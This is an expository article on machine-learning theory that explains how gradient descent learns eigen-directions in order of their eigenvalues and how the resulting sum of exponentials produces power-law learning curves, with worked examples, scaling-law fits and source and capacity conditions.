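# How the implicit bias of gradient descent produces power-law learning curves

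## What are learning curves, power laws and implicit bias?

A learning curve plots a model's error on new data against a resource used in training, such as steps, examples, model size or computing power. For many models, from linear regression to large language models, the removable part of that error falls roughly as a power law, meaning it is proportional to the resource raised to a fixed negative exponent. One family of explanations attributes this to gradient descent, the procedure that fits nearly all of these models. Gradient descent learns some parts of a problem much sooner than others, although the quantity it minimises doesn't specify that order. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias. If the learning speeds spread widely enough, and in the right proportions, the combined error from all the parts falls as a smooth power law.

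### Error and its floor

In a small prediction problem, an input x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is y = 2x plus random noise of variance 0.25. The model predicts wx, where w is its only adjustable weight. Its test error is its average loss on examples it did not train on. With squared loss, which is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the test error is (w − 2)² + 0.25. No predictor can get below 0.25, because the noise is unpredictable. The excess error is the test error minus this minimum. At w = 1.5, the test error is 0.5 and the excess error is 0.25.

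Papers define excess error differently. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "excess" only for the gap between a trained model and the best model of the same size. It counts the gap between that best model and the best possible predictor separately, as approximation error. Excess error in the wider sense is the sum of the two gaps.

Language models use another loss, cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (word or word fragment) that came next, averaged over a text. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model.

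### Gradient descent and the directions of the data

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the training loss. For example, without noise, the loss ½(w − 2)² has slope w − 2. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at w = 0, the weight moves to 0.2, then to 0.38, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap to the minimum at w = 2. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the gap at time t is 2e^(−t). Ten steps of 0.1 amount to t = 1, when 35% of the initial gap remains under gradient descent and 37% under gradient flow. Theorists often prefer gradient flow because its equations are easier to solve.

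Both versions need the average slope over the whole data set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from one example or a small batch. One-pass SGD uses each example once, so the number of examples used is the number of steps times the batch size. Multi-pass SGD reuses examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 10, one pass takes 100 steps, while five passes take 500 steps and process 5,000 examples, of which only 1,000 are distinct. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fit the number of examples processed and the number of distinct examples as separate variables. In their formula, a repeated example still helps an undertrained model, but only new examples reduce overfitting, which is the fitting of accidental patterns in a particular training set.

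When a linear model has several inputs, how fast it learns depends on how they vary together. Suppose a model predicts body mass from height and arm span, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The covariance matrix has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. Here the matrix sends (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.8) and (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), so the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so people differ much more in overall size than in arm span relative to height. Under gradient flow, a linear model learns along each eigenvector independently, and faster where the eigenvalue is larger.

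### Reading an exponent off a plot

If excess error equals c·R^(−p) for a resource R, then its logarithm is log c − p·log R. On log-log axes this is a straight line with slope −p. For example, if the excess error is 0.8 after 1,000 examples and 0.2 after 16,000, the error has fallen by a factor of 4 while the data grew by a factor of 16. Since 4 = 16^0.5, the exponent p is 0.5.

The floor can make this reading badly wrong. If an irreducible error of 1 is added to both points, the totals become 1.8 and 1.2, and a straight line through them gives a slope of 0.15, less than a third of the true value. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same problem in published work. On six models from Pythia, a public series of language models, leaving out the floor cut the fitted exponent for model size nearly in half. They warn that the error can exceed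 a factor of two in other cases. A plot of total loss should therefore curve on log-log axes, even when the excess follows a perfect power law.

The exponential decay in the one-weight example also differs from a power law, because its curve bends ever more steeply downward on such axes. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a power law and an exponential to the losses of small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) as the training data grew. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. If the error along each direction of a linear model decays exponentially, no single direction can explain a power-law curve.

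The meaning of a power law also depends on which resource is on the horizontal axis. A law in training time describes one model over a single run. A law in data describes separate runs on increasing numbers of examples, and a law in model size describes models of increasing size trained on the same data. The compute law describes the best result for each total number of arithmetic operations. One-pass training of a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (adjustable weight) per token.

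These laws can have different exponents, even when their horizontal axes look alike. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that practitioners shrink the step size on a schedule fitted to the planned length of a run. Halfway through a long run, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for half the length, so the data law cannot be read from one run's time curve. Theoretical results mostly concern training time, but *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) notes that few scaling studies treat it separately from compute.

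### The empirical law and its exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E stands for the entropy of text. The second term is the shortfall of a perfectly trained model of limited size, and the third is the cost of stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample. They obtained α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built on its advice.

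*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) has since corrected those numbers. It recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula, getting exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02, and a loss floor of 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged a loss that it should have summed. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, shifting the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

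For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original unrounded constants predict a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23 is excess. The refit predicts 1.97, of which 0.16 is excess. The predicted losses differ by only about 3%, but the excess, which is the part a theory of learning has to explain, is almost a third smaller in the refit.

The compute exponent follows from the other two. For a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest when the size term and the data term shrink in proportion to each other, and the excess then falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the refitted values, αβ/(α + β) is 0.18, so halving the excess takes about 49 times the compute.

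More recent fits give different exponents. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to a grid of 134 runs at Meta and got 0.34 for parameters and 0.31 for data. On another group's 404 runs, the same formula gave 0.27 and 0.24. They also found that the formula fails at the edges of both grids, because extra parameters help more when there is more data. To correct this, they raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k. On the Meta grid, k is about 0.31 and the inner exponent for size is 0.73. With ample data, the excess loss then falls with model size with an exponent of 0.73 × 0.31, or about 0.23, compared with 0.34 in the older formula. The new formula cut the error of predictions far outside the grid from 5.2% to 0.7%, which is a good reason to take the lower exponent seriously.

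Even when the formula is settled, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to larger scales, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Forecasts of the loss can still be accurate. Marin, an open language-model project, predicted the final loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's documentation page for one model in the series. But if most of the loss is floor, a small percentage error in the total is a much larger percentage error in the excess above the floor, so an accurate forecast of the loss may not determine the exponent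 precisely.

The exponents can be quite different outside language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) gives 0.81 for model size and 0.57 for data on measurements of individual biological cells. A theory that predicts exactly 0.34 therefore matches only one fit of one formula to one kind of data.

### Two senses of implicit bias

In the older and more common sense, implicit bias concerns which solution training ends at. Suppose a model with two weights has one training example, with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (0, 5) and (2.5, 0). Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (2, 1), so it ends at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, which is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. This preference for small weights comes from the algorithm and its starting point, not from the loss.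 In classification, under suitable losses, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

The other sense concerns the path, meaning what the model has learned at each moment before training ends. In the body-mass example, gradient descent fits the effect of overall size early and the effect of relative arm span late. If training stops halfway, the predictor depends almost entirely on size. D'Amico and colleagues use the term "training-time implicit bias" for a related effect in simple classifiers, whose intermediate states resemble the best solutions available at the weight size they have reached.

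Explanations of power-law learning curves rest mainly on this second sense of implicit bias, the order in which gradient descent learns. With unlimited data and some variance in every direction, a linear model has only one best solution, so a preference among endpoints has no effect. The order of learning still determines how much error remains at each step, which is what the curve shows.

### Three meanings of "quadratic"

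Squared loss is quadratic in the prediction error. For a linear model, it is also quadratic in the weights, so its gradient is a linear function of the weights and the training equations are easy to solve.

A quadratic model is one whose output is quadratic in its weights, for instance uvx in place of wx. Both formulas describe the same straight lines, but they learn differently. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set the gradient-flow equations side by side. For a target slope of 1, and with λ for the average of x², they are

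dw/dt = −λ(w − 1) for the linear model,

du/dt = −λv(uv − 1) and dv/dt = −λu(uv − 1) for the product.

Each factor changes at a rate proportional to the other factor's current size. The linear model's slope initially grows at rate λ from w = 0. The product uv initially grows at rate 0.0002λ from u = v = 0.01, which is five thousand times slower, and speeds up as the weights grow.

A hidden unit with a squared activation squares a weighted sum of its inputs, so its output is quadratic in both the inputs and their weights. This changes which functions the network can represent, whereas replacing w with uv changes only how the network learns them.

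### Kernels and feature learning

A model can be linear in its weights but nonlinear in its input. To fit a parabola, for example, we can replace x with the list of features (1, x, x²) and predict a weighted sum of the three. Learning the weights is then ordinary linear regression, using the covariance matrix of the features and its eigenvectors. The kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists, here k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ + x²x′². If the weights start at zero, each gradient step adds multiples of the training examples' feature lists. The prediction at a new point is therefore a weighted sum of kernel values between that point and the training inputs, which we can compute without using the features themselves, even if there are infinitely many. The directions of learning are then eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input that take the place of eigenvectors.

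A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, but it is nearly linear for small weight changes. The change in output is then roughly each weight's change times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, summed over all weights. These derivatives act as features, and the matrix of their inner products across inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that networks train as linear models at infinite width and a low learning rate. Training in which the tangent kernel stays nearly constant is called the fixed-feature, or lazy, regime. In feature learning, the kernel changes to suit the task. The product model uvx can train in either regime. Its derivatives with respect to u and v are vx and ux, so its tangent kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. To reach a slope of 1 from u = v = 0.01, both weights must grow to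 1, and the kernel grows ten-thousandfold. From u = 100 and v = 0, v only needs to reach 0.01 while u barely moves, so the kernel stays almost the same. Nam and colleagues describe the same effect in two-layer linear networks, where only the layer with smaller weights learns if the imbalance between the layers is large.

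## Which directions does gradient descent learn first in a linear model?

In a linear model, gradient descent learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first, as long as its steps are not too large. An exact formula gives how fast it learns each direction.

### The solution for each direction

Suppose a model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs times their weights, and let w* be the weights with the lowest error. Gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error. If the inputs have mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the slope of this loss at w is Σ(w − w*). A step of size η therefore takes the weights from w to w − ηΣ(w − w*). Subtracting w* from both sides gives a rule for the weight error:

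w(t+1) − w* = (I − ηΣ)(w(t) − w*)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. When inputs are correlated, Σ mixes the weights, so an error in one weight affects the next step of the others. Rotating the coordinates to the eigenvectors of Σ removes the mixing. Along the k-th eigenvector, Σ only multiplies by the eigenvalue λₖ. The component δₖ of the weight error along that eigenvector therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − ηλₖ) at each step, and after t steps

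δₖ(t) = (1 − ηλₖ)^t δₖ(0).

Under gradient flow, the factor after time t is e^(−λₖt). Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, use the same rotation and point out that each direction's learning speed depends only on its eigenvalue.

For example, if two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies the weight error by 0.9 along the strong direction and by 0.999 along the weak one. After 100 steps, the error is about 0.00003 of its initial size along the strong direction and 0.90 along the weak one. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes 44 steps in the strong direction and about 4,600 in the weak one.

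The excess error is the sum of λₖδₖ² over all directions, where λₖ appears because a wrong weight adds more error when the inputs vary more along its direction. When δₖ shrinks by some factor, that direction's contribution shrinks by the square of the factor. In the example, the weak direction's contribution is still 82% of its initial value after 100 steps.

### Why the strongest direction holds back the weakest

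A larger step size would speed up learning along the weak direction, but the error along the strong direction shrinks only if 1 − ηλ₁ lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ₁. With a larger η, every step overshoots the best weight by more than the previous gap, and training diverges. In the example, η must stay below 2, so the weak direction keeps more than 98% of its weight error at every step. At η = 1, the strong direction reaches its best weight in one step, but the weak one takes about 100 steps to shrink its error to 37%. In general, with η = 1/λ₁, it takes about λ₁/λₙ steps to shrink the error to 37% along the weakest direction, where λₙ is the smallest eigenvalue.

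Near the upper limit on the learning rate, the order of learning can reverse. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2022) shows that above η = 1/λ₁ the strongest component overshoots its best value at every step, and above 2/(λ₁ + λₙ) it becomes the slowest to learn. In the example, where the second threshold is 1.98, 100 steps at η = 1.99 leave 37% of the weight error in the strong direction and 13% in the weak one. The paper also proves that such large steps can give better predictors when the test measure puts more weight on weak directions than the training loss does. But "strongest first" is a safe summary for most purposes, because the range of learning rates that reverses the order is narrow when the eigenvalues spread widely (here it runs from 1.98 to 2), and gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, has no such range.

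### Where training ends

With a finite training set, the same equations hold if Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and w* is a best fit to the training data. If there are fewer examples than weights, some eigenvalues of this matrix are exactly zero. The factor per step for those eigenvalues is 1, so the weights keep their initial values along the corresponding directions however long training runs. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace.

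If the weights start at zero, training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) splits the proof into two parts. First, the gradient of the loss is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero are always such a sum too. Second, only one perfect fit has this form, and it has the smallest norm. Any other perfect fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it differs from this one by a vector z that is perpendicular to all of those inputs. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other fit's squared norm is larger by the squared norm of z.

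In the earlier example with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 5, training from zero ended at (2, 1). The frozen direction is (1, −2). Training from (1, −2) keeps that component and ends at (3, −1), which fits equally well but has a squared norm of 10 instead of 5. According to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), varying the starting point in this way can produce every perfect fit.

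The smallest-norm result doesn't determine the order in which gradient descent learns the directions. Suppose we add a third direction with eigenvalue 0 to the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Starting from zero, gradient descent learns the strong direction first with a step size of 0.1 and the weak one first with a step size of 1.99, but it ends at the same smallest-norm weights in both cases. Ridge regression can find these weights without any training steps. It minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty μ times the squared norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that its solution approaches the same weights as μ goes to zero.

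### Stopping early as a filter

If training from zero stops after t steps, the weight along direction k has reached a share

1 − (1 − ηλₖ)^t ≈ 1 − e^(−λₖηt)

of its final value. The approximation holds for small steps. This share is close to 1 where λₖ is well above 1/(ηt) and close to 0 where λₖ is well below it. Early stopping therefore acts as a soft filter, which passes strong directions, blocks weak ones and lets through part of those in between. Longer training lowers the threshold.

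Ridge regression is also a filter. It scales the final weight along direction k by λₖ/(λₖ + μ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two formulas with the ridge penalty set to μ = 1/(ηt):

| λₖηt | Share learned by gradient flow | Share kept by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
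| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

After 100 steps of the running example, ηt is 10, so the first and last rows correspond to its weak and strong directions. The two filters nearly agree on weak directions, where both shares are close to λₖηt, but differ on strong ones. Gradient flow leaves a remainder of e^(−λₖηt), while ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + λₖηt), which is still 9% in the last row. No other ridge penalty makes the two filters equal for all eigenvalues.

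Filtering is useful because the training outcomes contain noise. With n examples and noise of variance σ², the risk formulas of Ali and colleagues imply that fitting a direction completely adds about σ²/n to the excess error, whatever its eigenvalue. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, this is 0.0025 per direction. Fitting a direction helps only if it removes more error than it adds. Fitting weak directions often doesn't, and gradient descent fits them last, so stopping early enough avoids most of the error they would add.

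The difference between the filters matters more for some targets than for others. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty. For predictions on new inputs, their proof holds only on average over targets with no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction, but its constant may be larger and it makes stronger assumptions about the inputs.

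The reverse guarantee fails when the target lies mainly along strong directions, because the part of the target that ridge regression leaves unfitted there becomes its main source of error. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−2) and the k-th direction's contribution to the initial error falls slightly faster than k^(−9). By the rates of Wu and colleagues, the excess error of well-stopped gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9). Ridge regression can guarantee no better than n^(−4/5) for such problems, even with the best penalty. With a million examples and equal constants, these rates differ by a factor of 3.4.

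Stopping early doesn't always help, even with very noisy data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, solved a classification problem in which some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. Their kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part, which lets the model memorise the random labels. At the end of training, the filter on a linear direction with eigenvalue λ is λ/(λ + c), where c is the strength of the higher-order part relative to the linear part. This is the ridge formula, so the higher-order part acts as a built-in penalty. If c is too small, the test error rises late in training and early stopping is necessary. If c is large enough, the test error falls until the model has fitted every random label. At the value of c between these cases, training to the end gives the lowest test error possible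 with any stopping time and any kernel in the family.

### From vectors to functions

The derivation carries over to every model of the form f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, list kernel methods, random-feature models and networks in the lazy regime among them. Let r(x) be the gap between the model's output at x and the best prediction there. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate −E[φ(x′)r(x′)], where E averages over inputs x′. Multiplying by φ(x) gives the change in the gap itself:

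dr(x)/dt = −E[K(x, x′)r(x′)]

where K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is the kernel. Averaging against the kernel now does the job of multiplying by Σ. An eigenfunction ψₖ is a function that this averaging only rescales, so that E[K(x, x′)ψₖ(x′)] = λₖψₖ(x). The component of the gap along ψₖ then decays as e^(−λₖt), exactly as before.

What the model learns first therefore depends on which functions have large eigenvalues. In one important case these functions are slow waves. Suppose the inputs are angles θ, spread evenly around a circle, and the kernel depends only on the difference δ between two angles, with K(δ) = K(−δ). Averaging the kernel against a wave of frequency m gives

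E[K(δ)cos(mθ − mδ)] = cos(mθ)·E[K(δ)cos(mδ)] + sin(mθ)·E[K(δ)sin(mδ)].

The last average is zero because the contributions of δ and −δ cancel. The wave cos(mθ) is therefore an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is E[K(δ)cos(mδ)], the amount of frequency m in the kernel. The same holds for sin(mθ). Smooth kernels have small eigenvalues at high frequencies, so gradient descent learns the high-frequency parts of the target late.

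*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates these eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer network. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus an adjustable constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The eigenvalue for frequency m is 1/(π²m²) when m is odd and at least 3, and it also falls as 1/m² when m is even. Learning time should therefore grow as m², so that frequency 15 takes 25 times as long as frequency 3. In the paper's experiments with actual networks, the exponent was between 1.94 and 2.15.

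The preference for low frequencies depends on the kernel. Basri and colleagues found that in a network without bias terms, the eigenvalues for odd frequencies from 3 upwards are exactly zero, so the network can learn frequency 4 but never frequency 3. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) gives a kernel whose eigenvalues are proportional to h²m²·e^(−h²m²/2), where m is the frequency and h is a width parameter. These eigenvalues rise with frequency before they fall. At h = 0.3, the eigenvalue for frequency 5 is 8.5 times the one for frequency 1, so gradient descent learns frequency 5 first.

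The eigenfunctions also depend on the distribution of the inputs, because the eigenfunction equation averages over it. If the inputs are concentrated in some places, the eigenfunctions are generally no longer pure waves. The eigenvalues determine the order of learning, so "low frequencies first" is a special case of "large eigenvalues first".

### When the strongest directions are irrelevant

The formula for the speed does not include the target. In the height and arm span example, the eigenvalues are 1.8 for overall size and 0.2 for relative arm span. Suppose one model predicts a quantity that depends only on overall size, and another predicts a quantity that depends only on relative arm span. Both start from zero and train by gradient flow on the same inputs. At t = 1, the first model has 2.7% of its initial excess error left and the second has 67%. The second model needs nine times as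 long to reach any given fraction of its initial excess error, although the two tasks are equally simple to write down.

In the second task, overall size accounts for 90% of the variance of the inputs but doesn't help predict the outcome. If training starts from zero, the weight for overall size is already correct and stays at zero. If training starts from random weights, gradient descent corrects that weight first and only much later learns the weight for the direction that does predict the outcome. With a finite sample and noisy outcomes, gradient descent also fits the noise along overall size first.

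A direction isn't learned sooner because its best weight is larger. The weight along direction k moves at λₖ times its remaining distance from the best value. Doubling the best value doubles both the initial speed and the distance to cover, so learning 90% of it takes the same time. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar pattern in networks, which fitted low frequencies first even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

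The eigenvalues determine the order of learning, but the shape of the learning curve also depends on how much of the initial error lies along each direction. Under gradient flow, each direction's contribution to the excess error falls at a rate of 2λₖ times its current size. If a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 initially contributes 100 times as much error as a direction with eigenvalue 1, the two contributions therefore start falling equally fast. The weak direction's contribution keeps falling long after the error along the strong direction has nearly vanished, so most of the learning curve follows the weak direction. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (2024) treats the eigenvalues and the alignment of the initial error with the eigenvectors as separate ingredients of the test error.

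## How many learning speeds add up to a power law?

The error along a single direction decays exponentially, and a sum of a few exponentials still bends downward on log-log axes. With very many directions, the sum can follow a straight line. As gradient descent finishes learning one group of directions, a slower group accounts for most of the remaining error. If each group is slower than the previous one by a fixed factor and starts with less error by another fixed factor, the total error falls as a power law.

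### The error as a sum

Number the directions from strongest to weakest. Suppose that the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−a) and that the k-th direction contributes k^(−b) to the initial excess error. The constant a is the spectrum exponent and b is the error-share exponent, which must be greater than 1 for the initial error to be finite. With small steps of size η, the k-th direction's contribution shrinks by a factor of exp(−2ηt·k^(−a)) in t steps. The excess error after t steps is therefore

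E(t) = Σ k^(−b) · exp(−2ηt·k^(−a)),

where the sum runs over all directions k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With a = b = 2, the eigenvalues and the initial contributions are both 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the initial error is about 1.64. These exponents occur, for example, when the inputs lie on a circle and the target is +1 on one half and −1 on the other. This square wave is a sum of waves with odd frequencies m and amplitudes proportional to 1/m, so each wave contributes to the squared error in proportion to 1/m². The eigenvalues of Basri and colleagues' very wide network also fall as 1/m².

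### The argument by cutoff

At ηt = 100, the exponential factor in the example is exp(−200/k²). It is 0.0003 for the 5th direction, 0.36 for the 14th and 0.92 for the 50th. Gradient descent has almost finished the first few directions and has barely started on those far beyond the 14th. The change happens around the direction where 2ηt·k^(−a) = 1, which is

K = (2ηt)^(1/a).

As an approximation, we can treat every direction before K as fully learned and every direction after it as untouched. The remaining error is then the sum of k^(−b) over all k above K. For large K this is close to the integral of k^(−b) from K to infinity, which equals K^(−(b−1))/(b − 1). Inserting the formula for K gives

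E(t) ≈ (2ηt)^(−(b−1)/a) / (b − 1).

The error falls as a power of time, with exponent s = (b − 1)/a, called the source exponent. In the example, s = 1/2. When ηt grows from 100 to 400, K doubles from 14 to 28, and the error beyond K halves.

A larger b makes the curve steeper, because less of the error lies along weak directions. A larger a makes it flatter if the error shares stay the same, because the eigenvalues fall faster and gradient descent takes longer to learn each successive direction.

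### The integral and its constant

The cutoff gives the right exponent but not quite the right constant, because gradient descent learns the directions near K only partially. To include them, we can replace the whole sum by an integral over k and substitute z = 2ηt·k^(−a):

E(t) ≈ ∫ k^(−b) · exp(−2ηt·k^(−a)) dk = (1/a) · (2ηt)^(−s) · ∫ z^(s−1) · e^(−z) dz,

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. The last integral depends only on s. It is the Gamma function Γ(s), which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies Γ(s + 1) = s·Γ(s). The result is

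E(t) ≈ (Γ(s)/a) · (2ηt)^(−s).

This equals the cutoff estimate multiplied by Γ(s + 1). For s between 0 and 1, that factor lies between 0.88 and 1, so the cutoff estimate is at most 13% too high.

In the example, Γ(1/2) = √π and the formula becomes 0.886/√(2ηt). It gives an error of 0.063 at ηt = 100 and 0.031 at ηt = 400, compared with 0.071 and 0.035 from the cutoff estimate. The power law sets in early. At ηt = 1, when gradient descent has learned little beyond the first direction, the formula is only 3% below the exact sum.

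### When the directions run out

The straight line continues only while there are slower directions left to learn. If the problem has just 100 directions, again with a = b = 2, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001.

| ηt | Error with infinitely many directions | Error with 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 400 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.00029 |
| 40,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0000002 |

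At first, the two columns differ by about 0.01, which is the error that the missing directions would have contributed. Near ηt = 10,000, gradient descent nears the end of learning the 100th direction, and the finite problem has no slower directions. From there to ηt = 40,000, the error halves in the infinite problem but falls more than a thousandfold in the finite one, whose curve approaches the single exponential exp(−0.0002ηt). If the problem has infinitely many directions and only the model is limited to 100 of them, the error never falls below the amount that lies along the other directions.

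The same two stages occur outside machine learning. In *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020) simulated a ring of 300 nodes, one starting with the value 1 and the rest with 0. At each step, a random pair of neighbours replaced their values with their average. The squared distance from complete agreement fell as time to the power −1/2. Exponential decay must take over eventually, but the smallest eigenvalue sets its rate, and that eigenvalue shrinks as the inverse square of the ring's size. On large rings, the power law therefore describes the decay better for a long time.

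### The condition behind the power law

The error E(t) can follow a power law even if the eigenvalues and error shares don't each follow one. Let F(λ) be the total initial error along all directions with eigenvalues up to λ. At time t, most of the remaining error lies along directions with eigenvalues below about 1/(2ηt), so E(t) is roughly F(1/(2ηt)). More precisely, if F(λ) is asymptotic to C·λ^s as λ → 0, then E(t) is asymptotic to C·Γ(s + 1)·(2ηt)^(−s) as t → ∞. Karamata's Tauberian theorem gives the converse, that if E(t) is asymptotic to a constant times t^(−s), then F(λ) is asymptotic to a constant times λ^s.

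*Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2022) uses this condition as an upper bound. If F(λ) is at most a constant times λ^s, gradient descent with a suitable constant step size reduces the error at least as fast as t^(−s). The paper also proves that this exponent is the best possible, even if the eigenvalues are known to fall as a power law. Two problems with different a and b but the same s therefore have the same exponent in time.

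Gradient descent's implicit bias determines the order of learning, and the threshold 1/(2ηt) falls in the same way for every problem. The data, the features and the target determine how much error lies below the threshold, and therefore whether the learning curve follows a power law and with what exponent. The table below combines power-law and exponential spectra with power-law and exponential error shares, where c and d are positive constants.

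| Eigenvalues | Error shares | F(λ), up to constants | Error over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−a) | k^(−b) | λ^((b−1)/a) | Power law with exponent (b − 1)/a |
| e^(−ck) | e^(−dk) | λ^(d/c) | Power law with exponent d/c |
| e^(−ck) | k^(−b) | (log 1/λ)^(−(b−1)) | Logarithmic, as (log ηt)^(−(b−1)) |
| k^(−a) | e^(−dk) | exp(−d·λ^(−1/a)) | Stretched exponential, as exp(−C·(ηt)^(1/(a+1))) |

The second row, where two exponentials give a power law, is closely related to the first. In the example with a = b = 2, we can sort the directions into the groups 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. From one group to the next, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 4, and the group's total error falls by a factor that approaches 2. Now suppose each group has only one direction, with an eigenvalue 4 times smaller and an error share 2 times smaller than the one before, so both fall exponentially. Then d/c is log 2/log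 4, which is again 1/2. The curve wobbles around the straight line by only about 0.2%, because the learning speeds come in separate steps.

If the spectrum is exponential and the shares follow a power law, the error falls only logarithmically, because too much of it lies along directions that are extremely slow to learn. With eigenvalues e^(−k) and shares 1/k², gradient descent has learned about log(2ηt) directions at time t, and the remaining error is about 1/log(2ηt). Halving the error requires squaring 2ηt, for instance from a thousand to a million. Lin and colleagues proved a similar result for one-pass SGD. The excess error falls as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples when the eigenvalues fall as 1/(k·log^a(k + 1)), only slightly faster than 1/k, and the best weights have the same average size along all directions.

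In the last row, the weak directions hold so little error that the curve falls faster than any power law. The cutoff argument also fails here. With a = 2 and shares e^(−k), all directions beyond the 14th together hold an error of about 0.0000005 at ηt = 100. The 7th direction has lost 98% of its initial error by then, but it still contributes about 0.000015, or 30 times as much. The error therefore falls more slowly than the cutoff argument implies. The magnitude of its logarithm grows as the cube root of time instead of the square root.

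### Source and capacity conditions

Statisticians who study kernel methods describe the same two ingredients with a capacity condition and a source condition. The capacity condition requires the eigenvalues to fall at least as fast as some rate, such as k^(−a), which limits how many directions a model can learn in a given time. The source condition limits how much the target depends on directions with small eigenvalues. If wₖ is the best weight along direction k, the sum of λₖ^(−q)·wₖ² must be finite for some number q. A larger q makes the condition stricter, because dividing by λₖ^q magnifies the terms with small eigenvalues.

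These conditions can be written in terms of a, b and s. When training starts from zero, the k-th error share is λₖwₖ², so wₖ² = k^(a−b). The sum in the source condition is finite exactly when q is below s − 1. At q = 0, the sum is the squared norm of the best weights, so the target has a finite norm if s is above 1 and an infinite norm if s is 1 or less. Tasks are easy if s is above 1 and hard if s is below 1.

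The square wave is a hard task, with s = 1/2. Since a = b, every wₖ is 1, and no weights of finite norm reproduce the target exactly. The error still goes to zero, because a missing weight along a weak direction adds little to it. Meanwhile, the squared norm of the weights keeps growing, roughly as the square root of training time.

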